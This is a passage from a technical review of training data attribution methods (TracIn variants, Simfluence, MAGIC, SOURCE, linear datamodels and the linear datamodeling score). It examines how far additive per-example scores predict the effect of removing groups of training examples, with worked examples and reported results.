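The first term alone is the gradient version of TracIn-Ideal. The second term is a gradient–Hessian–gradient product between z and all the examples in its batch, including z itself. The factor of ½ appears because the Shapley value splits each pair's interaction equally between its two members.

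If A and B from the example above are in the same batch and the validation loss is ½(θ − 1)², the joint step moves the parameter from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The first term gives each example −0.5, for a total of −1.0, which is twice the real change. The second term adds 0.25 to each, which brings the total to the correct −0.5. Half of A's 0.25 is a correction it would need even on its own, and the other half is its share of the interaction with B.

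The method needs only one product of H_val with the batch's summed gradient at each step, so one extra backward pass is enough to score every example in the batch. In the experiments, training with second-order scores took about twice as long as ordinary training, while first-order scores added almost no time.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on the Pile, a large collection of texts from 16 domains. They first checked the expansion on random subsets of a batch. At a learning rate of 0.001, the relative error in the loss change was generally below 5% with the first-order term and below 2% with both terms. At 0.0001, the errors were generally below 10% and 4%. Wang and colleagues attribute these larger relative errors to dividing by tiny loss changes.

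The second-order term changed the downstream results much less:

| Test | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the original text for a heavily paraphrased query | 32.3 | 32 |
| Average rank for a query on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 |
| Domain match, Wikipedia queries | 14.5 | 18.9 |
| Domain match, Stack Exchange queries | 16.3 | 20 |
| Domain match, GitHub queries | 30.5 | 29 |
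| Reduction in training steps after removing texts scored as harmful | about 25% | about 25% |

The ranks are out of about 320,000 texts. Domain match is the share of the 1,000 top-scoring texts that come from the query's own domain, divided by that domain's share of the whole dataset. These tests measure retrieval and data cleaning. They don't compare the predicted effects of removing groups with the results of retraining, so the improvement on some domains is only indirect evidence that the interaction term is accurate.

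The formula also misses most interactions by design, because the outcome at each step starts from the parameters that the full run reached, even if S leaves out examples that helped to reach them. The training batches held 16 texts, so at any step a text could interact with at most 15 others. Wang and colleagues suggest that many copies of a text in the training set would lower each copy's score through the interaction term, but this happens directly only when the copies share a batch. A copy in an earlier batch can lower a later copy's score by shrinking its gradient, as A did to B, but this doesn't measure the effect of removing both.

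Wang and colleagues made a further approximation by training with a version of Adam but computing the scores as if the optimizer were plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent, the gradients in a batch add up, so examples in the same step interact only through the curvature of the validation loss. Adam, which is used to train most language models, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so examples in the same step also interact in their effect on the parameters.

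### Simulating the loss

*Simfluence* (2023) takes a different route and models the loss on one test example from step to step without looking at gradients:

loss after the step = α × loss before the step + β

Each training example has a multiplicative and an additive number, and a batch's α and β are the sums of these numbers over its examples. If two examples in separate batches each have α = 0.5 and β = 0, a loss of 100 falls to 50 after the first and to 25 after the second. Each example alone would lower the loss by 50, but together they lower it by 75. The distance to 1 halved in the same way in the two-step example, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25.

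For single-example batches A and then B, subtracting the four outcomes gives

interaction = (α_B − 1) × (the change in loss due to A)

Here that is −0.5 × −50 = +25. A and B are redundant when α_B is below 1, because B lowers the loss less after A has lowered it, and complementary when α_B is above 1, because B then lowers it more. If α_B is 1, as in a purely additive simulator, A and B don't interact in that order.

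This simulator needs only two numbers for each pair of training and test examples, which limits the interactions it can represent. B's effect on the test loss depends only on the loss just before the step on B, not on which examples produced that loss. So a near-copy of B and an unrelated example that lower the loss by the same amount have the same interaction with B. The simulator also can't represent an example that is redundant with one helpful earlier example and complementary to another.

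The researchers fine-tuned two language models, T0 with 3 billion parameters and a version of T5, on three language tasks and recorded the training runs. Each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100 for two of the tasks, and 1,024 from a pool of 1,536 for the third. Of the 32 runs for each setting, they used 22 to fit and tune the simulator and the other 10 to test it.

The full simulator had a lower mean squared error and a higher rank correlation than its additive version in all seven settings. One setting was fine-tuning a small part of T0 on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There, the full simulator had an error of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.89, compared with 3.10 and 0.54 for the additive version. In some other settings, the errors varied so much between test runs that the improvement is uncertain. A purely multiplicative simulator had a better rank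 correlation than the full one for T5 on COPA, a task of choosing the more plausible continuation.

The correlation here compares the final losses of different test examples within a run, so it doesn't measure how well the simulator ranks the effects of removing different training groups. An additive simulator also keeps subtracting the same amounts even when the loss is close to its floor, which hurts its predictions but has little to do with interactions between particular examples.

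### Differentiating through the whole run

An additive estimate can be wrong because the derivative is poorly estimated, because training is noisy, or because the outcome responds nonlinearly to changes in the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) largely removes the first two sources of error. It gives each training example a weight that multiplies its loss, and computes the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to all the weights.

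The calculation starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and moves backwards through the training run. At each step, it computes how the weights of that batch's examples affect the test loss, then carries the gradient back to the previous parameters. In plain gradient descent, this means multiplying by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the batch loss. Each example's score is the sum of its contributions across steps. The calculation doesn't need an inverse Hessian.

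In the one-pass example, the final parameter is 0.5w_A + 0.5w_B − 0.25w_A w_B. At w_A = w_B = 1, its derivative with respect to either weight is 0.25, which is exactly the effect of removing that example alone. Adding the two derivatives to predict the effect of removing both examples gives an error of 0.25, which is due entirely to their interaction. The classical formula gives 0.125 per example at the final parameter of 0.75, because it treats an unfinished run as if it had converged.

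Ilyas and Engstrom also fix every source of randomness, including the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Removing an example sets its weight to 0 and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged. They suggest averaging the predictions for several seeds to get the average effect over training runs.

Even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in one example's weight can lead to a quite different result in some training setups. The derivative is then exact but useless for predicting the effect of a removal. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the algorithm that MAGIC uses, calls a setup "metasmooth" if its derivatives do predict nearby behaviour, and shows how to modify training to make it so. Ilyas and Engstrom's results therefore apply to training runs adjusted to be smooth, and a standard run may behave less predictably.

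### Accuracy as more data are removed

The usual measure for these methods is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes over random training subsets, averaged over test examples. Ilyas and Engstrom report a score of 0.96 for an additive estimate that uses the exact derivative, tested by removing random sets of 1% of the training data for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25, so most of their error came from how they approximate the derivative. The comparison somewhat disadvantages them, because they are designed to predict the average over training runs and the test used one fixed run.

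Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the exact derivative's accuracy at two removal fractions, with 300 retrained models for each. All the runs in the table held the randomness fixed:

| Model and data | Source | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on TinyStories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

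Ilyas and Engstrom also found that scores fell as they removed up to 20% of the data. They attribute this to curvature in the space of data weights, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate further from the full training set. On ResNet-9, the squared correlations are about 0.83 and 0.60, so even the exact derivative leaves roughly 17% of the variance in outcomes unexplained at 1% and 40% at 5%. (This treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, so it is only approximate.)

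For random groups of k examples, the variance of the additive part is proportional to k, and the variance due to pair interactions grows at least as fast as k². If pair interactions were the only cause of the unexplained variance, increasing the group size from 1% to 5% should therefore multiply the ratio of unexplained to explained variance by at least 5. The actual ratio rises from about 0.21 to 0.65, a factor of about 3. Some of the error at 1% may therefore come from an erratic response of the training run to small changes, although higher-degree interactions could also slow the growth.

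The fall in the score overstates the error that an additive model must make. When 5% of the data are absent, the average effect of each remaining example may differ from its effect in the full dataset. Interactions cause this change, but a different additive model, fitted to subsets of that size, could capture part of it. Ilyas and Engstrom claim that their estimate is close to the best linear one only near the full dataset.

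On TinyStories, by contrast, the score doesn't fall at all. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 2,048 chunks of text, so 5% is only about 100 examples. A short fine-tuning run probably moves the parameters less than training from scratch, so curvature has less effect. Removing random subsets is also a weak test for rare but strong interactions. A random 5% removal has a 0.25% chance of including both members of a given pair of near-duplicates, so on average this would happen in fewer than one of the 300 retrained models.

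The exact derivative requires a separate backward pass through training for each test example, and Ilyas and Engstrom put each pass at three to five times the computation of training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by differentiating combinations of test examples and reconstructing the individual scores. With 100 passes for 500 test examples, their best method scored 0.45 on ResNet-9 and 0.55 on TinyStories when 1% of the training examples were removed, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for the exact derivative. In both settings, approximating the derivative lost much more accuracy than assuming additivity did.

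### Approximate unrolling

Summarising the training run takes less computation than differentiating through every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), introduced SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate stay constant within each one. It needs only a few saved checkpoints.

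Consider a segment of K steps and a direction in which the average loss has curvature σ. SOURCE multiplies an example's average gradient in that direction by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ

and divides by the number of training examples. When the curvature is high, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the classical influence formula. When the curvature is low, it is close to ηK, because training hasn't had time to converge in that direction. Each later segment then multiplies the result by exp(−ηKσ), using its own values of η, K and σ. Later training therefore erases an early example's effect quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in the others.

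For the one-pass run, with K = 2, σ = 1 and an average gradient of −0.75 over the two steps, SOURCE estimates that removing either example lowers the final parameter by 0.24. The true decrease is 0.25, and the classical formula gives 0.125. Removing both examples lowers the parameter by 0.75, but SOURCE estimates 0.47 because its scores are still additive.

Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods in regression, image classification and text classification. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or that had trained in several stages. This suggests that part of the error usually attributed to removing examples as a group comes from using the wrong derivative. However, SOURCE estimates an effect averaged over the random choice of batches, while MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular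 run. Ilyas and Engstrom did not include SOURCE among their baselines.

Training noise varies between seeds by about the same amount whether we remove ten examples or a thousand, but the effect of removal grows with group size. In tests that use fresh seeds, noise can therefore hide the effects of small groups. An additive estimate may then score better on moderately large groups than on small ones, before interactions lower its score on even larger groups.

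### Large language models

For language models, the best evidence of near-additivity comes from fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 300,000 instruction-and-answer examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When they removed random 1% subsets of the examples, the exact derivative scored 0.97 on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also got near-perfect scores for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text when they removed small fractions of the data.

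These results cover only random groups, not coherent ones such as all documents by one author. They also cover only the influence of the fine-tuning data, with the pretrained model as a fixed starting point.

Much less is known about pretraining. The GPT-2 scores from Wang and colleagues cover it and suggest that the timing of an example matters. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages had positive scores in the first few iterations, then negative ones, and finally scores near zero. The contribution of papers from a scientific archive was far larger than their share of the data. But the learning rate also changed during this period, so the pattern isn't due only to what the model had already learned, and the scores leave out interactions between steps.

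Exact differentiation through pretraining would have to include the first steps, when the parameters change fastest. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could make the rest of the run smooth by first training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then can't account for any data used in those first steps.

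## Linear datamodels and their tests on random subsets

TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC all compute scores from gradients, so when their predictions fail, the cause may be the gradients or the assumption of additivity. To build a linear datamodel, researchers retrain the network on many random subsets and fit an additive function directly to the outcomes, without computing scores from gradients. With enough retraining, the function's predictions on subsets of that kind are close to the best that any fixed list of scores could make. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues did this for two image datasets, training about four million networks in all.

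### Fitting a datamodel

Each datamodel predicts the outcome for one target example, such as one test photograph. Ilyas and colleagues fitted it in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each with the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Train a network from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each network's margin on the target example.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from a list of zeros and ones marking which training examples the subset contained.

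The result is a function β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ, where βᵢ is the weight of example i. Every target example needs its own regression, but all the regressions can share one pool of networks. If the target is itself a training example, the regression uses only the subsets that leave it out.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and FMoW, with 21,404 satellite images in 62 categories of land use. Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-18 on FMoW:

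| Fraction of data | CIFAR-10 networks | Accuracy | FMoW networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

A CIFAR-10 network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one GPU, so 300,000 of them took about 59 GPU-days.

The regression has 50,000 unknown weights for each CIFAR-10 target image, and the outcomes are noisy. Ilyas and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to zero, and tuned its strength for each target image on held-out networks. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than a fit to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

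### New subsets of the same size

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. Across all pairs of target image and subset, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99.

Pooling the target images makes this figure easier to reach. Suppose the average margins of the test images have a standard deviation of 5, while the margin of any one image has a standard deviation of 0.5 across subsets. A datamodel that predicted each image's average margin regardless of the training subset would have a pooled correlation of 0.995. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three randomly chosen target images separately, and the linear relationship held within each one, which is better evidence than the pooled correlation.

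### Separating noise from missing interactions

No function of the subset can predict how margins differ between training runs on that subset. Let ĝ be the fitted datamodel and g* the linear function that best approximates v, the average outcome over runs, on random subsets. The expected squared error of the datamodel on a single training run is then

training noise + E[(ĝ − g*)²] + E[(g* − v)²]

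The middle term is estimation error, which shrinks as the fit includes more networks. Only the last term comes from interactions, and a Fourier analysis of v can split it into parts by interaction degree.

Ilyas and colleagues compared the datamodels' error with the error of a perfect predictor of v, which comes only from training noise. The gap is an upper limit on the interaction term because it also includes estimation error. Averaging 100 networks per subset has a similar purpose in the correlation test, since it cuts the noise variance to a hundredth.

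A test that doesn't separate training noise from the effect of the subset can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about linearity. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimate that for the median test image, with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the variance between training runs is 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. Noise therefore makes up 77% of the variance in single runs. If interactions caused a fifth of the variance between subsets, they would account for only 4.5% of the total, and a linear datamodel could miss them completely and still look close to optimal.

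Noise can also be mistaken for interactions. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report an average rank correlation of only 0.32 between predictions and outcomes for individual CIFAR-10 images, using datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks. If those outcomes were single runs, with as much noise as Vary and colleagues found, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.48. A score of 0.32 would then correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 with v, or about half of its variance. The other half would include both interactions and the estimation error from fitting to only a third as many networks as in the main experiment.

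### How the subset size changes the weights

A weight in a linear datamodel is the average effect of adding an example to a random subset containing a fraction α of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues describe the datamodel as approximately a tangent to v. If each example i is included independently with probability x_i, the expected outcome is a smooth function of these probabilities, and the datamodel is its linear approximation at the point where every x_i = α. Predicting the outcome of training on the full dataset means extrapolating from α to 1.

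The size of the resulting error depends on how many examples can replace one another. Suppose m training examples are interchangeable and any one of them raises the outcome from 0 to 1. An additional copy helps only if the other m − 1 are absent, so each copy's weight is (1 − α)^(m−1). Removing all m copies from the full dataset lowers the outcome by 1, while the datamodel predicts a fall of m(1 − α)^(m−1):

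| Fraction of data in each subset | 2 copies | 5 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.00004 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0000000001 |

Datamodels fitted to random halves of the training set correctly predict the effect of removing two copies, but they predict almost no effect from removing 20. With 10% subsets, the predicted effect is too large in every column, because the other copies are usually absent and each copy gets most of the credit. No single subset fraction gives correct predictions for groups of every size.

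Ilyas and colleagues saw this pattern in real images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted on 50% subsets did not pick out. For other images, the reverse happened.

They also tested the idea on simulated linear regressions with 125 examples and 150 yes-or-no features. Each feature appeared, on average, in 10% to 50% of the examples. They fitted datamodels to a million subsets and predicted the effect of removing every example with a given feature. Datamodels fitted to larger subsets were better at predicting the effect of removing examples with a rare feature, and those fitted to smaller subsets were better for common features.

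### Removing the examples with the largest weights

The datamodels had learned only from random subsets, so a harder test is to remove chosen groups from the full training set. Ilyas and colleagues took 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 FMoW test images, and for each one removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training examples. They chose the groups in five ways:

- the largest datamodel weights
- the most negative datamodel weights
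- the highest scores from influence functions
- the highest TracIn scores
- the shortest distances to the target in a network's internal representation

They retrained 10 or 20 networks without each group and compared the average change in margin with the sum of the removed weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, and the rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.94.

These groups were coherent, since the examples with the largest weights tend to look like the target and belong to its class. The result is therefore stronger evidence for additivity than the tests on random subsets. But the correlations again pool different images and a 128-fold range of group sizes, which raises them, and a high correlation does not mean that the summed weights match the size of the actual effects. The test also underrepresents groups whose examples mask one another's effects. Twenty interchangeable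 examples each have almost no weight at α = 0.5, so a search for large weights will not find them.

Further tests show where the predictions drift:

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing up to 10,240 CIFAR-10 images (20% of the data) | More unexplained variation, but the correlation stayed high |
| Removing groups that TracIn or influence functions scored as harmful | Lower correlation, but still high |
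| Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight | Negligible effect, as predicted |
| Retraining a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-9 | Somewhat less accurate |
| Comparing with random half-size subsets instead of the full data | Still predictive |

The zero-weight test does not rule out redundancy, because Ilyas and colleagues drew the images for this test at random from all the images with zero weight. A random draw rarely contains every member of a small cluster of similar images. To test for redundancy, one would have to remove the whole cluster.

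The framework allows any function of the subset, but Ilyas and colleagues used linear ones throughout. They admitted having "very little justification" for expecting linear functions to work and left the explanation open. More recent work fits surrogate models that can represent interactions, such as the kernels in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) and the tensor networks of Heidari and colleagues.

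### Margin, loss or probability

The apparent linearity also depends on which output the datamodel predicts. Consider a two-class model in which two training groups each add 2 to a test example's margin, starting from −1. Their effects on the margin are perfectly additive. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + exp(−margin)) and the loss is its negative logarithm, so the same training runs give different interactions on each scale:

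| Output | Neither group | One group | Both groups | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | +0.74 |
| Correct or not | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The groups look redundant on every scale except the margin, because the other outputs flatten once the model is confident. On the loss scale, the interaction stays large relative to the effects even for confident models. At high margins the loss is about exp(−margin), so removing one group multiplies it by about 7 and removing both multiplies it by about 55. The separate increases add up to about 13 times the original loss, while the joint increase is about 54 times the original loss.

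This does not make the margin the correct scale. If each of two groups lowered the loss by a fixed amount, their effects would add in the loss but not in the margin. In real networks, the effects might not be additive on either scale.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin partly because other outputs saturate. Over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were either always correct or always incorrect in every network they trained, so correctness gives a regression no variation to fit for those images. They also trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested whether each output was normally distributed across runs, as ordinary regression theory assumes. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, probability or loss, but not when it was the margin. This test concerns the distribution of the noise rather than additivity, and they describe it as only a heuristic.

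Scores computed from the margin predicted correctness better than scores computed from correctness itself. Across 100,000 networks, each training example's score was the average outcome of the networks trained on it minus the average outcome of the others. Summing these scores over a new network's training examples gave a prediction of whether it would classify an image correctly. The chance that a correct network received a higher prediction than an incorrect one was 0.555 with scores from correctness and 0.653 with scores from the margin (guessing gives 0.5). Replacing the differences in averages with a penalised regression on the margin raised it to 0.724.

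### The linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and colleagues' test on new subsets became the standard benchmark for attribution methods that need far less retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, named it the linear datamodeling score. To compute it for one target example:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain on each subset, several times if training is random, and average the target's output.
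3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs.

The final score is the average over target examples. Park and colleagues used 2,000 target examples and 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained five networks per subset. Their output function was the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the margin when there are only two classes.

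"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" treats linear datamodels as a reference that is near-optimal, because fitting one directly optimises almost the same quantity that the score measures, but too slow to be practical. Its faster method, TRAK, replaces the network with a linear model that uses the network's gradients as features, then applies the Newton formula for removing single examples from a logistic regression. It omits the leverage correction, which had little effect in the paper's experiments. TRAK averages over networks trained on random subsets, partly to handle duplicates better, because a half-size subset that contains one copy of an example omits the other about half the time. TRAK scored about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

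The score assumes additivity by construction, as *Daunce* (2025) states. If interactions matter, even the best possible per-example scores will give a result below 1. But poor per-example scores and noisy retraining also lower the result, so a low result alone can't show which of the three is responsible.

A high linear datamodeling score does not guarantee that the predicted effect of removing a group has the right size, or even the right sign. Suppose the scores of 100 examples in a 50,000-example dataset add up to 0.5, so that removing them is predicted to lower the output by 0.5. Subtracting 0.01 from every score in the dataset lowers the prediction for each half-size subset by exactly 250, so the ranking of the subsets and the linear datamodeling score stay the same. But the 100 scores now add up to −0.5, so removing those examples is predicted to raise the output by 0.5.

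### Noise in the score

Training noise limits how high the score can go. If λ is the ratio of training noise variance to the variance between subsets, and R is the number of networks per subset, Vary and colleagues show that noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R). Their analysis uses ordinary correlation, which was within about 0.02 of rank correlation in their experiments. Applying the formula to their estimates of λ gives the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach:

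| Model and task | λ | 1 network per subset | 5 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With the usual five networks trained per subset, even a perfect method would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10, so a reader could wrongly attribute the missing 0.23 to interactions between training examples. This limit also makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

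Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from the differences between networks trained on the same subset and subtracting it from the variance. Two networks per subset are enough for a reasonably accurate estimate. They also correct for the bias towards zero that the rank correlation has when there are few subsets. For a true rank correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed data, the expected score is about 0.41 with four subsets and 0.495 with 100, so this bias is minor in the standard protocol. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 did without it.

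These corrections make the score a more accurate measure of how well a method ranks random subsets. They do not separate the effects of poor attribution from the effects of interactions, and they leave the choice of subsets unchanged.

### Groups that random halves almost never remove

When each subset contains a random half of the data, it omits a given example with probability ½ and all of a given group of k examples with probability about 1/2ᵏ. A group of five is absent from about one subset in 32, and a group of 20 from about one in a million.

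| Group size | Chance that a random half omits all of it | Expected number among 100 subsets | Expected number among 300,000 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 25 | 75,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3 | 9,375 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1 | 293 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |

The standard protocol uses 100 subsets, so it tests the joint removal of a particular group of five examples about three times and almost never tests the removal of a particular group of 20. *Daunce* used 2,000 subsets, but the chance that at least one of them omits a given group of 20 is only 0.2%. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 subsets to fit their datamodels, and on average fewer than one of these would omit the whole group.

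Removing a group can have a very large effect on the model while barely changing the score. Suppose a model needs at least one of 20 interchangeable examples, and its margin falls by 10 if all 20 are missing. Across random halves of the training set, this adds only 10²/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, to the variance of the margin. A linear datamodel could give all 20 examples a weight of zero and still explain almost all of the variance. A high score is therefore good evidence that the datamodel predicts well on typical random subsets, but weak evidence that it predicts the effect of removing all the documents from one source or all the copies of one text.

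Smaller subsets would omit whole groups more often. A random 10% of the data omits a given group of 20 examples about 12% of the time. But it also omits most of the other training examples, so the experiment measures the group's effect on a much weaker model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 93.0% with all the data to 71.6% with a tenth of it.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes concepts in generated images to training images, raises a related objection. If an attribute is common in the training data, many examples of it remain after half of the data is removed, and the effect on the model may rise sharply only after enough of them are gone. *Concept-TRAK* describes the protocol as removing the most influential half, but Park and colleagues draw subsets at random, and random removal makes the problem worse. If 10,000 training images have the attribute, a random half contains about 5,000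 of them, varying by only about 1% between subsets, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when the attribute becomes rare.

The same paper objects to the computation the score requires. The score often needs 64 or more retrained models, and a minimal text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days to train, so the total exceeds 500 GPU-days. The paper proposes checking whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept instead. This requires no retraining, but it doesn't measure what would happen if those images were removed.

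Another substitute is the tail-patch score, which also avoids retraining and evaluates only the highest-ranked examples. *LoRIF* (2026) found that it agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score across all but one of the attribution methods it compared, and recommends it for models too large to retrain. But a method can score well on both and still fail to predict the effect of removing a group, because neither measure retrains a model without that group.

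*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a brittleness test alongside the linear datamodeling score. The test removes the training examples that a method ranks as most influential and counts how many must be removed before the model's prediction for a test input flips. It tests joint removals that sampling a random half of the training set would almost never produce, but the group is selected using the method's own scores. If 20 interchangeable examples each score near zero, the test is unlikely to remove them together.

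## What a linear datamodel leaves out

Poor attribution scores, noisy retraining and interactions between examples can all lower a linear datamodeling score. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found a way to measure the interactions separately by treating the training subset as random and using Fourier analysis to split the outcome function v into parts by interaction degree. A linear datamodel can match only the constant and first-degree parts.

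### Coordinates for random subsets

Suppose each example enters the training subset independently with probability p. (Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size of each subset instead, which makes little difference when the dataset is large.) In the expansion of v into products of zᵢ, the terms overlap. For example, z₁ and z₁z₂ are correlated, so there is no clear answer to how much of the variance each one explains. Fourier analysis avoids this by rescaling each zᵢ to have mean 0 and variance 1:

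φᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

At p = ½, φᵢ is +1 if example i is in the subset and −1 if it is not. For a set A of examples, let φ_A be the product of its members' φᵢ, with φ_A = 1 for the empty set. The examples enter independently, so the product of two different φ_A averages to zero. Every outcome function then has exactly one expansion

v(S) = Σ v̂(A) φ_A(S), summing over all sets A

where the Fourier coefficient v̂(A) is the average of v(S)φ_A(S) over random subsets. The variance of v is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. The Fourier weight at degree j, written Wⱼ, is the sum of v̂(A)² over all sets of j examples, so the variance is W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + … and each degree has its own share.

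At p = ½, the two toy cases with a pair of examples become

either suffices: ¾ + ¼φ₁ + ¼φ₂ − ¼φ₁φ₂

both needed: ¼ + ¼φ₁ + ¼φ₂ + ¼φ₁φ₂

For both the redundant and the complementary pair, W₁ is 1/8 and W₂ is 1/16, so the single-example terms account for two thirds of the variance. These terms are identical for the two pairs, but the pair terms have opposite signs.

Changing p does not change the interaction degree of v, but it does move weight from one degree to another. Any statement about how linear an outcome is therefore applies only to a particular p.

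### The weights and the error of the best linear datamodel

Every linear function of the zᵢ is a combination of the constant and the φᵢ. Because the φ_A are uncorrelated, the linear function with the smallest average squared error keeps the constant and first-degree terms of v and drops the others. Its error is

W₂ + W₃ + W₄ + …

This is the part of a datamodel's error that remains after removing training noise and estimation error. In terms of the original zᵢ, the weight of example i is

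βᵢ = v̂({i}) / √(p(1 − p)) = (average outcome with i) − (average outcome without i)

The difference on the right is the average influence of example i, so fitting a linear datamodel estimates the same number as comparing the networks that did and did not train on i. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes the two methods as essentially equivalent in theory, although their performance can differ in practice. One reason is that a comparison of averages includes random variation from all the other examples, while a regression can account for much of it. That may be why the penalised regression predicted correctness better than differences in averages did in Ilyas and colleagues' tests.

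The penalty in that regression can also cause errors in predicted group effects, even when there are no interactions. With unlimited data, a penalty on absolute values moves every first-degree coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smaller ones to exactly zero. Suppose 1,000 examples have a true weight of 0.001 each, their effects are additive, and the penalty takes 0.002 off every weight. Removing all of them lowers the outcome by 1, but the datamodel predicts no change.

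### Outcomes that need every member of a group

Let the outcome v be 1 if all k examples of a group are in the training subset and 0 otherwise. At p = ½, each zᵢ equals (1 + φᵢ)/2, so v is the product of k of these factors and all of its 2ᵏ coefficients equal 1/2ᵏ. The 2ᵏ − 1 non-constant coefficients contribute equally to the variance, and k of them are first-degree, so the best linear datamodel explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance.

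| Group size k | Variance explained | Weight of each example | Sum of weights | Sum of leave-one-out losses | Loss from removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 | 1 |

With five examples, the weights add up to 5/16, while removing the group from the full dataset lowers the output by 1. Training more networks would not help, because these are already the best possible weights for random halves. Leave-one-out effects overestimate the drop. Removing any one of the five from the full dataset also lowers the output by 1, so their effects add up to 5.

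At p = ½, a linear datamodel has the same explained variance for a group of k examples where any one suffices as for a group where all k are required. When any one suffices, the outcome is 1 minus a function that equals 1 only when all k examples are absent, so the calculation is the same with "in" and "out" swapped.

The share of variance explained also depends heavily on p. For the group of five complementary examples, it is 5p⁴(1 − p)/(1 − p⁵):

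| p | Variance explained | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 52% | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 3.28 |

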